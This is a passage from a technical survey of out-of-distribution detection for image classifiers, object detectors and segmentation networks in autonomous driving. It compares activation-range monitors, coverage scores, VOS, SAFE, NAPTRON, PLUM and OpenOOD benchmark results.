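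Under these assumptions, they proved that the network never suggests steering far left on a right bend. They could not prove that it never suggests steering straight ahead, and suspected that this was due to a limitation of the network itself. For some conditions, such as traffic in adjacent lanes, the small classifier was barely more accurate than chance, apparently because the late layers had dropped information that was irrelevant to steering.

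Simple boxes were often too loose for useful proofs, so the record sometimes also included the range of the difference between adjacent neurons. Suppose two neurons both range from 0 to 1, and the steering output is the first minus the second. The box allows outputs as low as −1. If the second neuron never exceeded the first by more than 0.2 in training, adding this limit rules out every output below −0.2. Recording these differences adds only one range per neuron, whereas an octagon needs limits for every pair of neurons.

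### Gaussian intervals and tolerated violations

A single odd training image can stretch a box. If 99 images give a neuron the value 1 and one image gives it 9, the range extends to 9. Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, in *Gaussian-based runtime detection of out-of-distribution inputs for neural networks*, replace the minimum and maximum with an interval around the mean:

$$[\mu_{c,i} - k\sigma_{c,i}, \ \mu_{c,i} + k\sigma_{c,i}]$$

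where $\mu_{c,i}$ and $\sigma_{c,i}$ are the mean and standard deviation of neuron $i$ on training images of class $c$. They use $k = 2$, which covers about 95% of the values if these are Gaussian. In the example, the interval ends at about 2.7 instead of 9.

With intervals this narrow, a single value outside its interval shouldn't trigger a warning. In a layer of 40 independent neurons, an ordinary image would have two values outside their intervals on average, and only 13% of ordinary images would have none. The monitor therefore counts the values inside their intervals and warns if there are too few. If it checks several layers, it warns when any one of them has too few.

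Results for a digit network show how the choice of layer affects detection. The network has eight layers, numbered from input to output, and the false alarm rate here is the share of warnings that were wrong:

| Layers watched | False alarm rate | New-class images detected |
|---|---|---|
| All four (5 to 8) | 9.8% | 80.0% |
| Last three (6 to 8) | 7.5% | 79.5% |
| Last two (7 and 8) | 6.8% | 76.4% |
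| Only layer 8 | 6.4% | 73.5% |
| Only layer 7 | 5.4% | 73.0% |
| Only layer 6 | 5.3% | 69.2% |
| Only layer 5 | 8.7% | 44.6% |

Adding layer 5 to the other three finds only 0.5% more of the unfamiliar digits and makes the warnings less reliable.

Hashemi and colleagues also repeated Henzinger and colleagues' tests, setting the vote threshold so that both monitors had similar false alarm rates. Gaussian intervals mostly performed about as well as boxes or better, and they were clearly better on CIFAR-10. Some neurons' histograms did not look Gaussian, so the advantage may come from tolerating violations and ignoring extreme training values rather than from the Gaussian model. Hashemi and colleagues acknowledge that both monitors sometimes had low detection rates or high false alarm rates, which they consider a problem for industrial use.

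With Gaussian intervals, the first proposition also no longer holds, because the monitor rejects a training image if enough of its values are unusual.

### RangeAD: counting violations across a whole network

Hinkamp, Klüttermann and Müller (2026), in *RangeAD*, apply the same idea to thousands of neurons at once and ignore the predicted class. For each neuron, they record two quantiles of its values on normal data, typically the 1st and 99th percentiles. The score is the number of neurons outside their intervals:

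$$s(x) = \sum_i \mathbf{1}\left[\, v_i(x) < Q_i(\sigma) \ \text{or} \ v_i(x) > Q_i(1-\sigma) \,\right]$$

where $v_i(x)$ is the value of neuron $i$, $Q_i(\sigma)$ is its $\sigma$-quantile, and the bracket counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. A higher score means a less familiar input.

With $\sigma$ at 1%, each neuron's value falls outside its interval for about 2% of normal inputs. In the test on images, the detector monitored 17,664 neurons in a SwinV2 transformer, so a normal image would have about 353 violations on average. The threshold for violations has to be well above that, and Hinkamp and colleagues suggest 10% of the neurons as an intuitive choice.

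They compared RangeAD with general anomaly detectors, including an isolation forest, which separates points by random splits, an autoencoder, which tries to reconstruct its input, and DeepSVDD, which learns to map normal data close to one point. On 12 datasets of tables, even the weakest of three RangeAD versions had an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.76 for the autoencoder, the best competitor. The next table gives AUROC on images and sounds, with $\sigma$ at 0.1%:

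| Unfamiliar inputs | RangeAD | Isolation forest | Autoencoder | DeepSVDD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optical illusions with animals | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.947 | 0.883 |
| Space photographs | 0.959 | 0.498 | 0.186 | 0.676 |
| Gunshots among city sounds | 0.914 | 0.694 | 0.800 | 0.793 |

The image results provide little evidence about harder cases. Space photographs look nothing like most ImageNet pictures, and the ID test images came from Imagenette, which covers ten easily classified ImageNet classes and includes images from the training set. The image tests also did not include nearest neighbours in feature space, ViM or other post-hoc methods designed for such networks.

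RangeAD's main advantage is that it needs little compute and memory. Scoring the image test set took about 0.013 seconds, compared with 0.8 seconds for the isolation forest and two to four minutes for the other two. These times exclude the network's own forward pass, which is reasonable if the system runs the network anyway. At four bytes per number, the recorded ranges for 17,664 neurons take up about 140 kilobytes, whereas a full nearest-neighbour bank for ImageNet needs gigabytes.

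On tabular data, ranges based on the minimum and maximum reached an AUROC of at most 0.76, while ranges based on quantiles reached nearly 0.80 but raised more false alarms. RangeAD also beat almost all its competitors when the network's weights were random and untrained. Much of its success on tabular data may therefore come from detecting extreme inputs, which random weighted sums can also reveal, rather than from anything the network learned.

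### Neuron activation coverage

A range doesn't record how often values occur inside it. If a neuron's values in training are always close to 0.1 or 0.9, its range still includes 0.5, which never occurred. *Neuron Activation Coverage* (Liu, Tian and colleagues, 2024) instead records the distribution of each neuron's values. The term "coverage" comes from software testing, where it measures how much of a program the tests have run.

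They first replace the neuron's value with a "state" that also reflects its influence on the decision:

$$\hat{z}_i = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha q_i}}, \qquad q_i = z_i \, \frac{\partial D_{\mathrm{KL}}(u \,\|\, p)}{\partial z_i}$$

Here $z_i$ is the neuron's value, $p$ is the vector of class probabilities, $u$ gives every class the same probability and $\alpha$ is a constant. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the network's output is from $u$, and its derivative measures how much a small change in the neuron's value would change that divergence. The last step maps the result to a value between 0 and 1.

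For a neuron in the penultimate layer with weight $w_{ci}$ for class $c$, and $C$ classes in total, the derivative is

$$\sum_c w_{ci} \left( p_c - \frac{1}{C} \right)$$

The earlier output had probabilities of 0.976, 0.018 and 0.007 for "car", "pedestrian" and "bicycle". For this output, a neuron with a value of 2, a weight of 1 for "car" and a weight of 0 for the other two classes has a derivative of 0.642. Its $q_i$ is therefore 1.28, and its state is 0.78 when $\alpha = 1$. If the neuron had a weight of 1 for all three classes, it would raise all logits equally and leave the probabilities unchanged, so its derivative would be 0 and its state 0.5, whatever its value.

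Next, the method estimates how common each state is. It divides the interval from 0 to 1 into bins, counts the training images in each bin and converts the counts into a density $\kappa_i$. The coverage of a state is

$$\Phi_i(\hat{z}_i) = \frac{\min(\kappa_i(\hat{z}_i), r)}{r}$$

where $r$ is the density that counts as full coverage. With 1,000 training images, 50 bins and $r = 1$, a bin with 40 images has a density of 0.04/0.02, or 2, and gets full coverage. A bin with 5 images has a density and coverage of 0.25, and an empty bin has a coverage of 0. The score for an input is the average coverage over the neurons in a layer, summed over the chosen layers, so a higher score means a more familiar input.

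Liu and colleagues compared this score with 21 other detectors. The table shows average AUROC for some of them, over four OOD datasets for the CIFAR networks and three for the ImageNet ones:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100 ResNet-18 | ImageNet ResNet-50 | ImageNet ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron activation coverage | 0.946 | 0.870 | 0.953 | 0.932 |
| ViM | 0.935 | 0.817 | 0.927 | 0.928 |
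| Nearest neighbours | 0.930 | 0.824 | 0.902 | 0.908 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.922 | 0.829 | 0.864 | 0.926 |
| ReAct | 0.904 | 0.804 | 0.937 | 0.857 |
| ASH | 0.785 | 0.806 | 0.957 | 0.516 |

Coverage was best on three of the four networks and close to ASH on the fourth. Its average FPR95 was 18.3% on CIFAR-10 and 40.1% on CIFAR-100, compared with 25.1% and 50.7% for ViM. However, the CIFAR-100 average includes a poor result on pictures of places, where coverage had an FPR95 of 73.6%, compared with 53.6% for the relative Mahalanobis distance. Most of the OOD datasets were also easy to tell apart from the training data, and the experiments did not test CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100.

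Much of the benefit comes from multiplying each neuron's value by its influence. With one layer of the ImageNet ResNet-50 and iNaturalist as the OOD data, FPR95 was 35.7% using the neuron values alone, 33.6% using the derivatives alone and 16.6% using their product. Unlike box monitors, the method requires a backward pass through part of the network for each image to compute the derivatives. But it needs little training data, and 1,000 images were enough for the ResNets.

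Detection performance is sensitive to $\alpha$ and to the choice of layers. With one layer on CIFAR-10, raising $\alpha$ from 100 to 1,000 increased FPR95 from 23.5% to 92.7%, close to random guessing. On CIFAR-100, using only the last block of layers gave an AUROC of 0.584, compared with 0.870 for all four blocks.

In *Revisiting Neural Activation Coverage for Uncertainty Estimation*, Franke, Förster and colleagues (2026) extended the method to networks that predict numbers instead of classes. They replaced the divergence with the Mahalanobis distance between the network's prediction and the average output on ordinary data. On six of ten small datasets with artificially shifted inputs as OOD data, coverage tracked the shift better than MC-Dropout and an ensemble of networks. They had tuned coverage on inputs shifted in the same way, which makes the test easier.

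On ordinary inputs, however, coverage correlated more weakly with prediction error than the other two methods did on seven of the ten datasets. Franke and colleagues see this as evidence that coverage responds specifically to unfamiliar inputs. It also means a high coverage score is little reason to trust a prediction, so a system that needs to catch errors on ordinary inputs would need a second check.

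### What separate checks miss

A single box ignores how neurons vary together, so in the example of two correlated neurons it accepts (2, −2) as well as (2, 2). The problem grows with the number of neurons. If the training vectors filled a round region that touched every side of the box, that region would take up 79% of the box with two neurons, but only about 3 × 10⁻²¹ of it with 40. Nearly all the accepted space would then be far from any training vector. Real unfamiliar inputs don't spread evenly through this space, so we can't calculate from volume alone how many land there, but the box accepts any that do.

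The number of violations can be a poor measure of how serious an anomaly is. If 50 neurons respond to the same visual feature, one unusual feature can cause 50 violations, while a more serious anomaly that affects only three neurons stays below the threshold. The count also doesn't reflect how far a value is outside its range. If the limit is 3, a neuron at 300 counts the same as one at 3.1, so a monitor that tolerates two violations can miss a single extreme value that a strict box would flag.

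Clustering recovers some of the missing information because several small boxes can follow the shape of the data more closely than one large box. *Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) combines Gaussian intervals with ideas from the box monitor. Neuron activation coverage accounts for some interaction between neurons, since each neuron's influence depends on the network's whole output, but it still looks up each neuron's state separately.

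Hashemi and colleagues had earlier suggested fitting a joint Gaussian to each small group of neurons, computing a Mahalanobis distance for each group and combining the groups' results by majority vote. These Gaussians would be much easier to estimate than a covariance matrix for the whole layer. For 2,048 features, the full matrix has about 2.1 million separate variances and covariances, while 256 groups of eight have only 9,216 in total. Such a monitor could flag the point (2, −2) only if the two correlated neurons were in the same group.

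## Detecting unfamiliar objects in road scenes

Most of the detectors described so far compute one score for a whole image. A street scene may contain dozens of cars, people and signs, with a single unfamiliar object among them. Flagging the whole image doesn't give the planning software that object's location. A lost tyre that covers 1% of the image may also barely change features averaged over the whole image.

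Driving requires knowing where objects are as well as what they are, so vehicles use object detectors, networks that draw a box around each object and give it a class and a confidence score. A typical detector produces about 1,000 candidate boxes per image, then discards those below a confidence threshold and removes near-duplicates. It learns to find the known classes and to treat everything else as background.

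### Mislabelled, ignored or flagged

Suppose a deer steps in front of a car whose object detector has no class for animals. There are three possible outcomes:

- Mislabelled: the object detector draws a box around the deer and labels it "pedestrian", and no alarm follows.
- Ignored: the object detector draws no box, so the deer becomes part of the background.
- Flagged: the object detector draws a box, and an OOD score marks it as unfamiliar.

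Dhamija and colleagues (2020), in *The Overlooked Elephant of Object Detection*, showed that object detectors often assign known classes to unknown objects with high confidence, even though the detectors learn to treat other objects as background.

An OOD score computed from a box can flag an unknown object that the object detector would otherwise mislabel, but not one that the detector ignores, because an ignored object has no box to score. Suppose a road test includes 100 unknown objects and the detector draws boxes around 30 of them. If the score flags 24 of those 30 at the usual threshold, FPR95 is 20%, because it is computed only over the objects with boxes. Of all 100 unknown objects, the system has flagged 24, mislabelled 6 and ignored 70.

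### Taking features from a single box

In a two-stage object detector such as Faster R-CNN, a backbone network turns the image into a grid of features, and a second component proposes regions that may contain objects. The detector crops the grid to each region and resamples the crop to a fixed size, usually 7×7. A small classification network, the head, then computes features and logits for that region. The energy score, the Mahalanobis distance and nearest neighbours apply to these features and logits as they do to those of a whole image.

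Single-stage object detectors such as RetinaNet and FCOS skip the proposals and predict boxes directly from each position in the grid. A monitor can use the activations at the position that produced a box, although several boxes may share that position. Even this is difficult in some architectures. In *FindMeIfYouCan*, Montoya, Gomez-Villa and colleagues (2025) tested only output-based scores on YOLOv8 because they found no hidden features that belonged to a single predicted object.

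### VOS: outliers made in feature space

Outlier exposure needs a collection of real outliers, which is hard to assemble for objects in traffic. Du, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *VOS*, generate artificial ones in feature space instead, which avoids having to produce realistic pictures of unknown objects. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the method in these steps:

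1. Fit a Gaussian to the features of the training objects in each class.
2. Draw points from these Gaussians and keep only those whose likelihood is below a threshold $\epsilon$. These are the virtual outliers.
3. Train the object detector as usual, with an extra loss that teaches a small logistic regression to separate real objects from virtual outliers by their energy.
4. In operation, use the output of the logistic regression as the OOD score for each box.

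The virtual outliers lie at the edge of a class. With two features, for example, the least likely 1% of points drawn from a Gaussian have a squared Mahalanobis distance above 9.2. Outliers this close to the class should produce a tight boundary around it if the features are roughly Gaussian and real unknown objects fall outside the same boundary.

The standard tests use two training sets, PASCAL-VOC, which contains everyday photos with 20 object classes, and BDD100K, which contains driving scenes. The OOD images come from two general photo collections, MS-COCO and OpenImages. With BDD100K as the training set, VOS had an FPR95 of 44.3% on MS-COCO and 35.5% on OpenImages, compared with 60.1% and 55.0% for the energy score on an ordinary object detector.

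VOS requires retraining, and its outlier generation depends on the structure of Faster R-CNN. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from recognising unknown objects. Lee, Park and Kang (2026) report in *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* that an earlier study found that the advantage of VOS largely disappears when the known and unknown objects both come from MS-COCO.

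### SAFE: layers that react to small changes

In *SAFE*, Wilson, Fischer and colleagues (2023) leave the object detector unchanged and train a separate small network to score its boxes. They use backbone layers that combine batch normalisation with a residual connection, which carries information past other layers. ResNet-50 has four such layers. Residual connections help preserve differences between inputs, and batch normalisation may cause the activation peaks that ReAct clips.

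One method makes a second version of every training image by shifting each pixel slightly in the direction that increases the object detector's error. It then trains a small network to distinguish clean objects from altered ones, using the detector's features from the same boxes in both versions. During operation, the network's output is the out-of-distribution (OOD) score. Training the network takes only five epochs and requires no OOD images.

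SAFE's best-known result is an FPR95 of 17.7%, compared with 48.3% for VOS, with PASCAL-VOC as the training set, OpenImages as the OOD set and a RegNetX backbone. With the same backbone and BDD100K as the training set, SAFE reduced FPR95 from VOS's 27.2% to 14.0% on OpenImages and from 36.6% to 21.7% on MS-COCO. But VOS did better on MS-COCO with a ResNet-50 trained on PASCAL-VOC, with an AUROC of 0.887 compared with 0.803 for SAFE.

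Later checks by Lee and colleagues suggest that SAFE mostly detects which dataset an image comes from. A score that responds only to objects should have an AUROC of about 0.5 on boxes that contain no object, but SAFE's differed from 0.5 by up to 0.44. They also replaced the known objects from PASCAL-VOC with objects of the same classes from MS-COCO, so that the known and unknown objects came from the same source. SAFE's AUROC then fell by 0.284, to roughly chance.

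This may result from how SAFE learns. The altered training images differ from the clean ones only in fine pixel noise, so the small network could learn to respond to image texture or compression. A deer filmed by the vehicle's own camera would have the same texture and compression as everything else in the frame.

### NAPTRON: matching activation patterns for each box

In *Detecting Out-of-distribution Objects Using Neuron Activation Patterns*, Olber, Radlak and colleagues (2023) extended their on-off pattern matching to object detectors. Their method, NAPTRON, stores one pattern for every correct box in the training images and scores a new box by the Hamming distance between its pattern and the closest stored pattern of its predicted class.

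The patterns come from the classification part of the head, which has only two to four layers, so choosing a layer is easier than in an image classifier. The choice still matters. For Faster R-CNN trained on PASCAL-VOC, AUROC was 0.710 with the features entering the head and 0.771 with the last hidden layer. Averaging the distance over all stored patterns, instead of taking the smallest, raised these to 0.766 and 0.773.

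The test on driving data is more demanding than the ones above. Olber and colleagues trained object detectors on four of the ten BDD100K classes (pedestrian, bicycle, car and traffic sign) and treated the other six as unknown. The known and unknown objects therefore appeared in the same kind of road scene. They counted a box as OOD only if it covered a labelled unknown object, whereas the standard test counts every box in an OOD image. FPR95 and AUROC were:

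| Object detector | NAPTRON | VOS | Energy | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 76.0%, 0.699 | 78.4%, 0.725 | 79.9%, 0.717 | 83.6%, 0.655 |
| RetinaNet | 87.4%, 0.647 | n/a | 90.8%, 0.544 | 87.9%, 0.604 |
| FCOS | 77.9%, 0.698 | n/a | 87.8%, 0.553 | 86.2%, 0.633 |

NAPTRON had the lowest FPR95 on all three object detectors, and it works on architectures that VOS doesn't support. The results are still poor, because at the usual threshold at least three quarters of the unknown objects that received a box stayed mislabelled.

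VOS did far worse here than in the standard test on BDD100K, with an FPR95 of 78.4% instead of 35.5% to 44.3%. Some of the difference comes from the test procedure, since Olber and colleagues also included boxes with very low confidence and averaged the results over classes. But separating a truck from cars on the same street is also harder than separating a photograph of a kitchen from one of a street.

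### One range check for the whole frame

Box monitors for classifiers keep separate ranges of neuron activations for each class, which is a problem for road images because one image may contain both a car and a pedestrian. The pedestrian also affects only a few neurons in a convolutional layer, and which ones depends on where the pedestrian stands. Ranges recorded for the pedestrian class would therefore mostly reflect the rest of the street scene.

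Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues (2022), in *Runtime Monitoring for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Object Detection Neural Networks*, applied their Gaussian intervals to a late layer of an object detector called PolyYolo, using 500 street images from the Cityscapes dataset. They did not separate the intervals by class, and they checked each image once. The monitor counts the violations in a new image and compares that count with the counts for 100 calibration images. It flags the new image if fewer than about 5% of the calibration images have at least as many violations.

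Each test used 100 images. The table shows how many the monitor flagged when it used the last hidden layer:

| Test images | Flagged |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Cityscapes images | 3 |
| Weak random noise (variance 0.02) | 7 |
| Stronger random noise (variance 0.04) | 91 |
| Weak adversarial noise | 65 |
| KITTI (another German driving dataset) | 100 |
| A2D2 (Audi's driving dataset) | 100 |

The monitor detects sensor faults well. It mostly missed weak noise, but this noise was also less harmful, since PolyYolo could still detect large objects. However, none of the tests contained unknown objects. A check on the whole frame could in principle respond to an object that the detector ignores, because it doesn't need a box. But a small object changes few neurons, so its effect on the count could easily be too small to distinguish from normal variation, and an alarm would not show where the object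 was.

Activations can also help predict the object detector's own errors. In *Introspection of 2D Object Detection Using Processed Neural Activation Patterns* (Yatbaz and colleagues, 2023), processing the raw activations before passing them to an error monitor reduced the share of missed errors on BDD100K by 14%.

### Unknown objects missing from the benchmark

Montoya and colleagues inspected the OOD images used in the standard test for VOS and SAFE and found that some contained known classes. For object detectors trained on PASCAL-VOC, 106 of the OOD images contained people or parts of people and 142 contained dining tables, both of which are known classes. The test assumes that the OOD images contain no known classes, so it counts every box in them as an error that the OOD score should flag. It would therefore count a correctly labelled person as an error.

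Missed objects cause a larger distortion. An ordinary Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K drew no boxes on 59% of the OpenImages pictures and 45% of the MS-COCO ones, and these images had no effect on AUROC or FPR95. When the detector does draw a box, it may be in the wrong place. In one picture, it missed the camels and drew a box labelled "car" elsewhere. Flagging that box improves the benchmark result, even though the system still hasn't found the camels.

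Montoya and colleagues removed the overlapping images, added new ones and sorted them by similarity to the training data. For PASCAL-VOC, "near" images show objects such as foxes and zebras, which resemble the known dogs and horses, and "far" images show less similar objects. For BDD100K, all the OOD images are "farther" because general photographs differ so much from road scenes.

They also compared boxes with the labelled positions of the unknown objects. A box matches an object if the area they share is at least half of the total area they cover together. This gives a rate for each outcome:

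$$\text{flagged} = \frac{F}{N}, \qquad \text{mislabelled} = \frac{M}{N}, \qquad \text{ignored} = \frac{N - F - M}{N}$$

where $N$ is the number of labelled unknown objects, $F$ is the number with a matching box that the score flags, and $M$ is the number with a matching box that keeps a known class.

On average, the systems flagged about 14% of near objects. For farther objects, the average was about 3% with scores that use the logits and about 9% with scores that use only hidden features. The systems ignored most of the unknown objects in every group. Mislabelling became rarer with distance.

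Unfamiliar objects that resemble a known class are easier to flag than those that don't, the reverse of the usual result in image classification. A likely reason is that the detector often draws no box around an object unlike any known class, so there is nothing to score. A fox looks enough like a dog that the detector draws a box around it, which an out-of-distribution score can then flag.

AUROC does not account for unknown objects that the detector ignores. On farther images with Faster R-CNN, a score based on an intermediate layer had an AUROC of 0.966 on MS-COCO and 0.977 on OpenImages, but methods of this kind flagged only about one in eleven unknown objects on average across architectures. Lowering the detector's confidence threshold would produce more boxes and could reduce the number of ignored objects, but would also cause more false detections.

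These rates don't directly predict performance on the road, because the OOD images are general photographs. A deer on a motorway might be easier or harder to find than a giraffe in a photo. Missing labels also affect the results, because flagging a real but unlabelled object counts as a mistake.

### Comparing boxes of the same size

Using a single threshold for all boxes can also produce uneven false alarm rates, because the features of a small, distant car differ from those of a large, nearby one or one cut off by the edge of the image. Lee and colleagues measured a Mahalanobis distance on BDD100K with a threshold meant to flag 5% of known objects. When they grouped the boxes by size and contact with the image border, the false alarm rate ranged from 0% to 36.6% across groups.

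Their method, PLUM, compares each box only with boxes of known objects in the same group. There are eight groups, from four size levels with and without border contact. PLUM first averages the features of the last backbone stage inside the box, normalises them and computes the negative Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean. It corrects this for the remaining effect of box size within the group to get a score $S$, and then ranks the score:

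$$u = \frac{1 + \#\{i : r_i \le S\}}{n + 1}$$

where $r_1, \dots, r_n$ are the scores of reference boxes in the group and the count covers those no higher than $S$. PLUM flags the box if $u$ is at most a chosen level $\alpha$. With 99 reference boxes and $\alpha = 5\%$, it flags a new box if no more than four of them have scores as low as the new one.

The false alarm rate, which is the probability of flagging a box that covers a known object, is at most $\alpha$ in every group. This guarantee requires the new box and the reference boxes to be exchangeable, meaning that any one of them was equally likely to be the new one. It doesn't require the features to be Gaussian.

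Real driving can break this assumption. PLUM takes its reference boxes from the object detector's training images, and boxes within one image are not independent. A familiar car in fog is not exchangeable with cars photographed in clear weather, so the false-alarm rate could exceed $\alpha$ when the weather changes. On ordinary BDD100K validation images, the false-alarm rates in the eight groups were between 2.6% and 5.8% with $\alpha$ set to 5%.

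The guarantee applies to each box, not each frame. At a level of 5%, a street with 20 known objects would still produce one false alarm per frame on average. The guarantee also doesn't limit how many unknown objects PLUM leaves mislabelled, and PLUM can't reduce the number that the object detector misses.

The next table compares scores on a Faster R-CNN trained on BDD100K. The "worst group" column gives the highest false alarm rate in any size and border group when the overall rate is about 5%. The last column shows how far AUROC is from 0.5 on boxes without objects, using the larger deviation of the two OOD datasets:

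| Score | FPR95, MS-COCO | FPR95, OpenImages | Worst group | Deviation on empty boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 60.0% | 56.0% | 52.9% | 0.154 |
| Nearest neighbours | 42.5% | 39.4% | 22.7% | 0.079 |
| ViM | 45.8% | 47.0% | 23.0% | 0.252 |
| VOS | 45.9% | 37.0% | 66.8% | 0.131 |
| SAFE | 23.9% | 14.0% | 24.1% | 0.435 |
| PLUM | 24.4% | 13.9% | 5.8% | 0.059 |

PLUM matches SAFE's detection rate and depends far less on the source of the image. It still depends on the source to some extent, since its AUROC on empty boxes was 0.735 with PASCAL-VOC as the training set and OpenImages as the OOD set.

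The choice of layer mattered as much as the grouping. On PASCAL-VOC, the same procedure had an average AUROC of 0.930 with the last backbone stage but only 0.650 with the last hidden layer of the head. The head's layers serve only the known classes, so they may drop other details. NAPTRON uses these layers, which may partly explain its high FPR95.

Grouping can also lower AUROC by removing an advantage that the ungrouped score gained from how the photographs were framed. On BDD100K with a transformer-based object detector, it reduced AUROC from 0.958 to 0.944. About a third of the boxes in OOD images touched the image border, compared with 2.7% of those around known objects.

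### Scoring every pixel

Semantic segmentation assigns a class to every pixel, so it doesn't need boxes. The network may mislabel a lost tyre as "car", or label it "road", which has the same effect as ignoring it. But every pixel also has features and logits, and an OOD score computed from these can flag the tyre even if the network labels it as road.

Road images have so many pixels that even a low false-positive rate can flag far more familiar pixels than a small unfamiliar object contains. A Cityscapes image has about 2.1 million pixels, so a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of familiar pixels marks about 105,000 of them, while a tyre 50 pixels wide and 50 high covers only 2,500. A practical system has to group flagged pixels into objects and discard scattered ones, but discarding them may also remove small obstacles.

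Benchmarks such as SegmentMeIfYouCan label the pixels of unexpected objects, so they can measure how many a method finds. In *Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection Performance on Autonomous Driving Datasets*, Henriksson, Berger and colleagues (2023) instead tested whether rejecting unusual pixels makes the remaining labels more reliable. They took three networks trained on Cityscapes and, for each of 19 classes, fitted a Gaussian to each network's outputs on correctly labelled pixels. A new pixel's score is its Mahalanobis distance to the Gaussian of its predicted class.

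They measured risk as one minus the intersection over union, which is the overlap between predicted and true regions divided by their combined area. Coverage is the share of labelled pixels that the system keeps. As an example of a safety requirement, they asked for a risk of at most 15% with a coverage of at least 50%. For the network that transferred best to other datasets, a DeepLab model with a ResNet-101 backbone, the results were:

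| Test images | Risk before rejection | Coverage at 15% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes, new cities | 19.1% | 98.7% |
| KITTI-360, Germany | 25.3% | 93.5% |
| A2D2, Germany | 31.2% | 42.7% |
| BDD100K, United States | 42.6% | 0.6% |
| BDD100K, Israel | 42.7% | 0.07% |

Rejecting a few pixels was enough to meet the risk limit on Cityscapes and KITTI-360, but on BDD100K the system would have to discard more than 99% of the image. The distance also ranked errors badly in some cases. With PSPNet, another of the networks, stricter thresholds increased the risk on several datasets because they removed more correct pixels than wrong ones.

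Even these results are optimistic, because Henriksson and colleagues varied the threshold separately over the range of distances in each image, which they acknowledge is infeasible during driving. However, some of the measured risk comes from differences in labelling, such as A2D2 dividing some broad Cityscapes classes into narrower ones.

The KITTI-360 result also shows why flagging a whole frame can be too cautious. The range monitor on PolyYolo rejected all 100 images from KITTI, an earlier dataset recorded in the same city, Karlsruhe. But a segmentation network trained on the same Cityscapes data could keep 93.5% of the pixels in KITTI-360 within the risk limit, though the comparison is loose because the networks differ. A monitor that rejects every image from a new camera or street could stop a vehicle in conditions its network can handle.

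## How the methods compare on shared benchmarks

Most of the results so far come from papers in which a detector's developers also chose the networks, the OOD datasets and the competing detectors. The same detector can look strong in one paper and weak in another, as NECO did on iNaturalist. A shared benchmark uses the same networks, datasets and competitors for every detector.

### What OpenOOD fixes

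Version 1.5 of OpenOOD, which Zhang and colleagues released in 2023, covers image classifiers trained on four ID datasets:

| ID dataset | Main network | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, places |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | Digits, house numbers, textures, places |
| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |
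| ImageNet | ResNet-50 | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, textures, OpenImage-O |

ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet that takes less compute to use. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 classes of ImageNet-21K, and NINCO has 5,879 hand-selected images. OpenImage-O is a set of general photographs.

Many detectors have settings to tune, and earlier papers often tuned them on the test data. OpenOOD supplies separate OOD validation images, whose classes don't appear in the OOD test sets. These images still share a source with one of the test sets, Tiny ImageNet for the CIFAR networks and OpenImage-O for the ImageNet networks. Auxiliary outliers used for training must also come from classes outside the OOD test sets. In the first version of OpenOOD, they included some of the test classes, so a network trained on them could learn those classes directly, which made detecting them an ordinary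 classification task.

OpenOOD's leaderboard, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), also lists two "full-spectrum" benchmarks. These add in-distribution images with covariate shift, such as blurred photos and drawings of known classes, which the detector should accept. Zhang and colleagues found full-spectrum detection difficult for every method they tried.

### The newest results

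Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026), in *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection*, ran 23 post-hoc detectors on OpenOOD's datasets. They used OpenOOD's own ResNet-18 for CIFAR-100 and a ResNet-50 with newer weights for ImageNet. Averaging their results within OpenOOD's near and far groups gives these AUROC values:

| Detector | CIFAR-100, near | CIFAR-100, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
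|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.803 | 0.779 | 0.725 | 0.815 |
| Energy | 0.811 | 0.798 | 0.544 | 0.514 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.802 | 0.829 | 0.808 | 0.882 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.808 | 0.815 | 0.706 | 0.887 |
| ViM | 0.771 | 0.810 | 0.650 | 0.923 |
| NCI | 0.810 | 0.818 | 0.680 | 0.905 |
| ReAct | 0.808 | 0.803 | 0.651 | 0.696 |
| SCALE | 0.810 | 0.815 | 0.680 | 0.758 |
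| PRISM | 0.741 | 0.885 | 0.761 | 0.943 |

Krumpl and colleagues introduce PRISM, a detector that joins normalised features from several layers into one vector and finds the principal subspace of the training vectors. Its score multiplies a Mahalanobis distance inside that subspace by the squared length of the residual outside it.

On near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100, no feature-based detector in the table beats the energy score. The relative Mahalanobis distance is the only one of the 23 detectors with an AUROC of at least 0.80 in all four columns. Mahalanobis++ does slightly better on ImageNet, with 0.809 and 0.923, but scores only 0.741 on near-OOD inputs for CIFAR-100.

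Krumpl and colleagues tested no retrained networks, so the comparison for those uses the 2023 results. On CIFAR-100, CIDER had an AUROC of 0.731 on near-OOD inputs and 0.805 on far-OOD inputs. Outlier exposure reached 0.883 on near-OOD inputs, well above every post-hoc method, and 0.814 on far-OOD inputs. Its auxiliary images and the Tiny ImageNet test images both come from ImageNet, though from different classes, so part of the near-OOD gain may come from recognising ImageNet images.

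### The same architecture with different weights

Zhang and colleagues also tested a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but with older weights. Comparing the two runs shows how much the ranking depends on training:

| Detector | Near, older weights | Near, newer weights | Far, older weights | Far, newer weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.760 | 0.725 | 0.852 | 0.815 |
| Energy | 0.759 | 0.544 | 0.895 | 0.514 |
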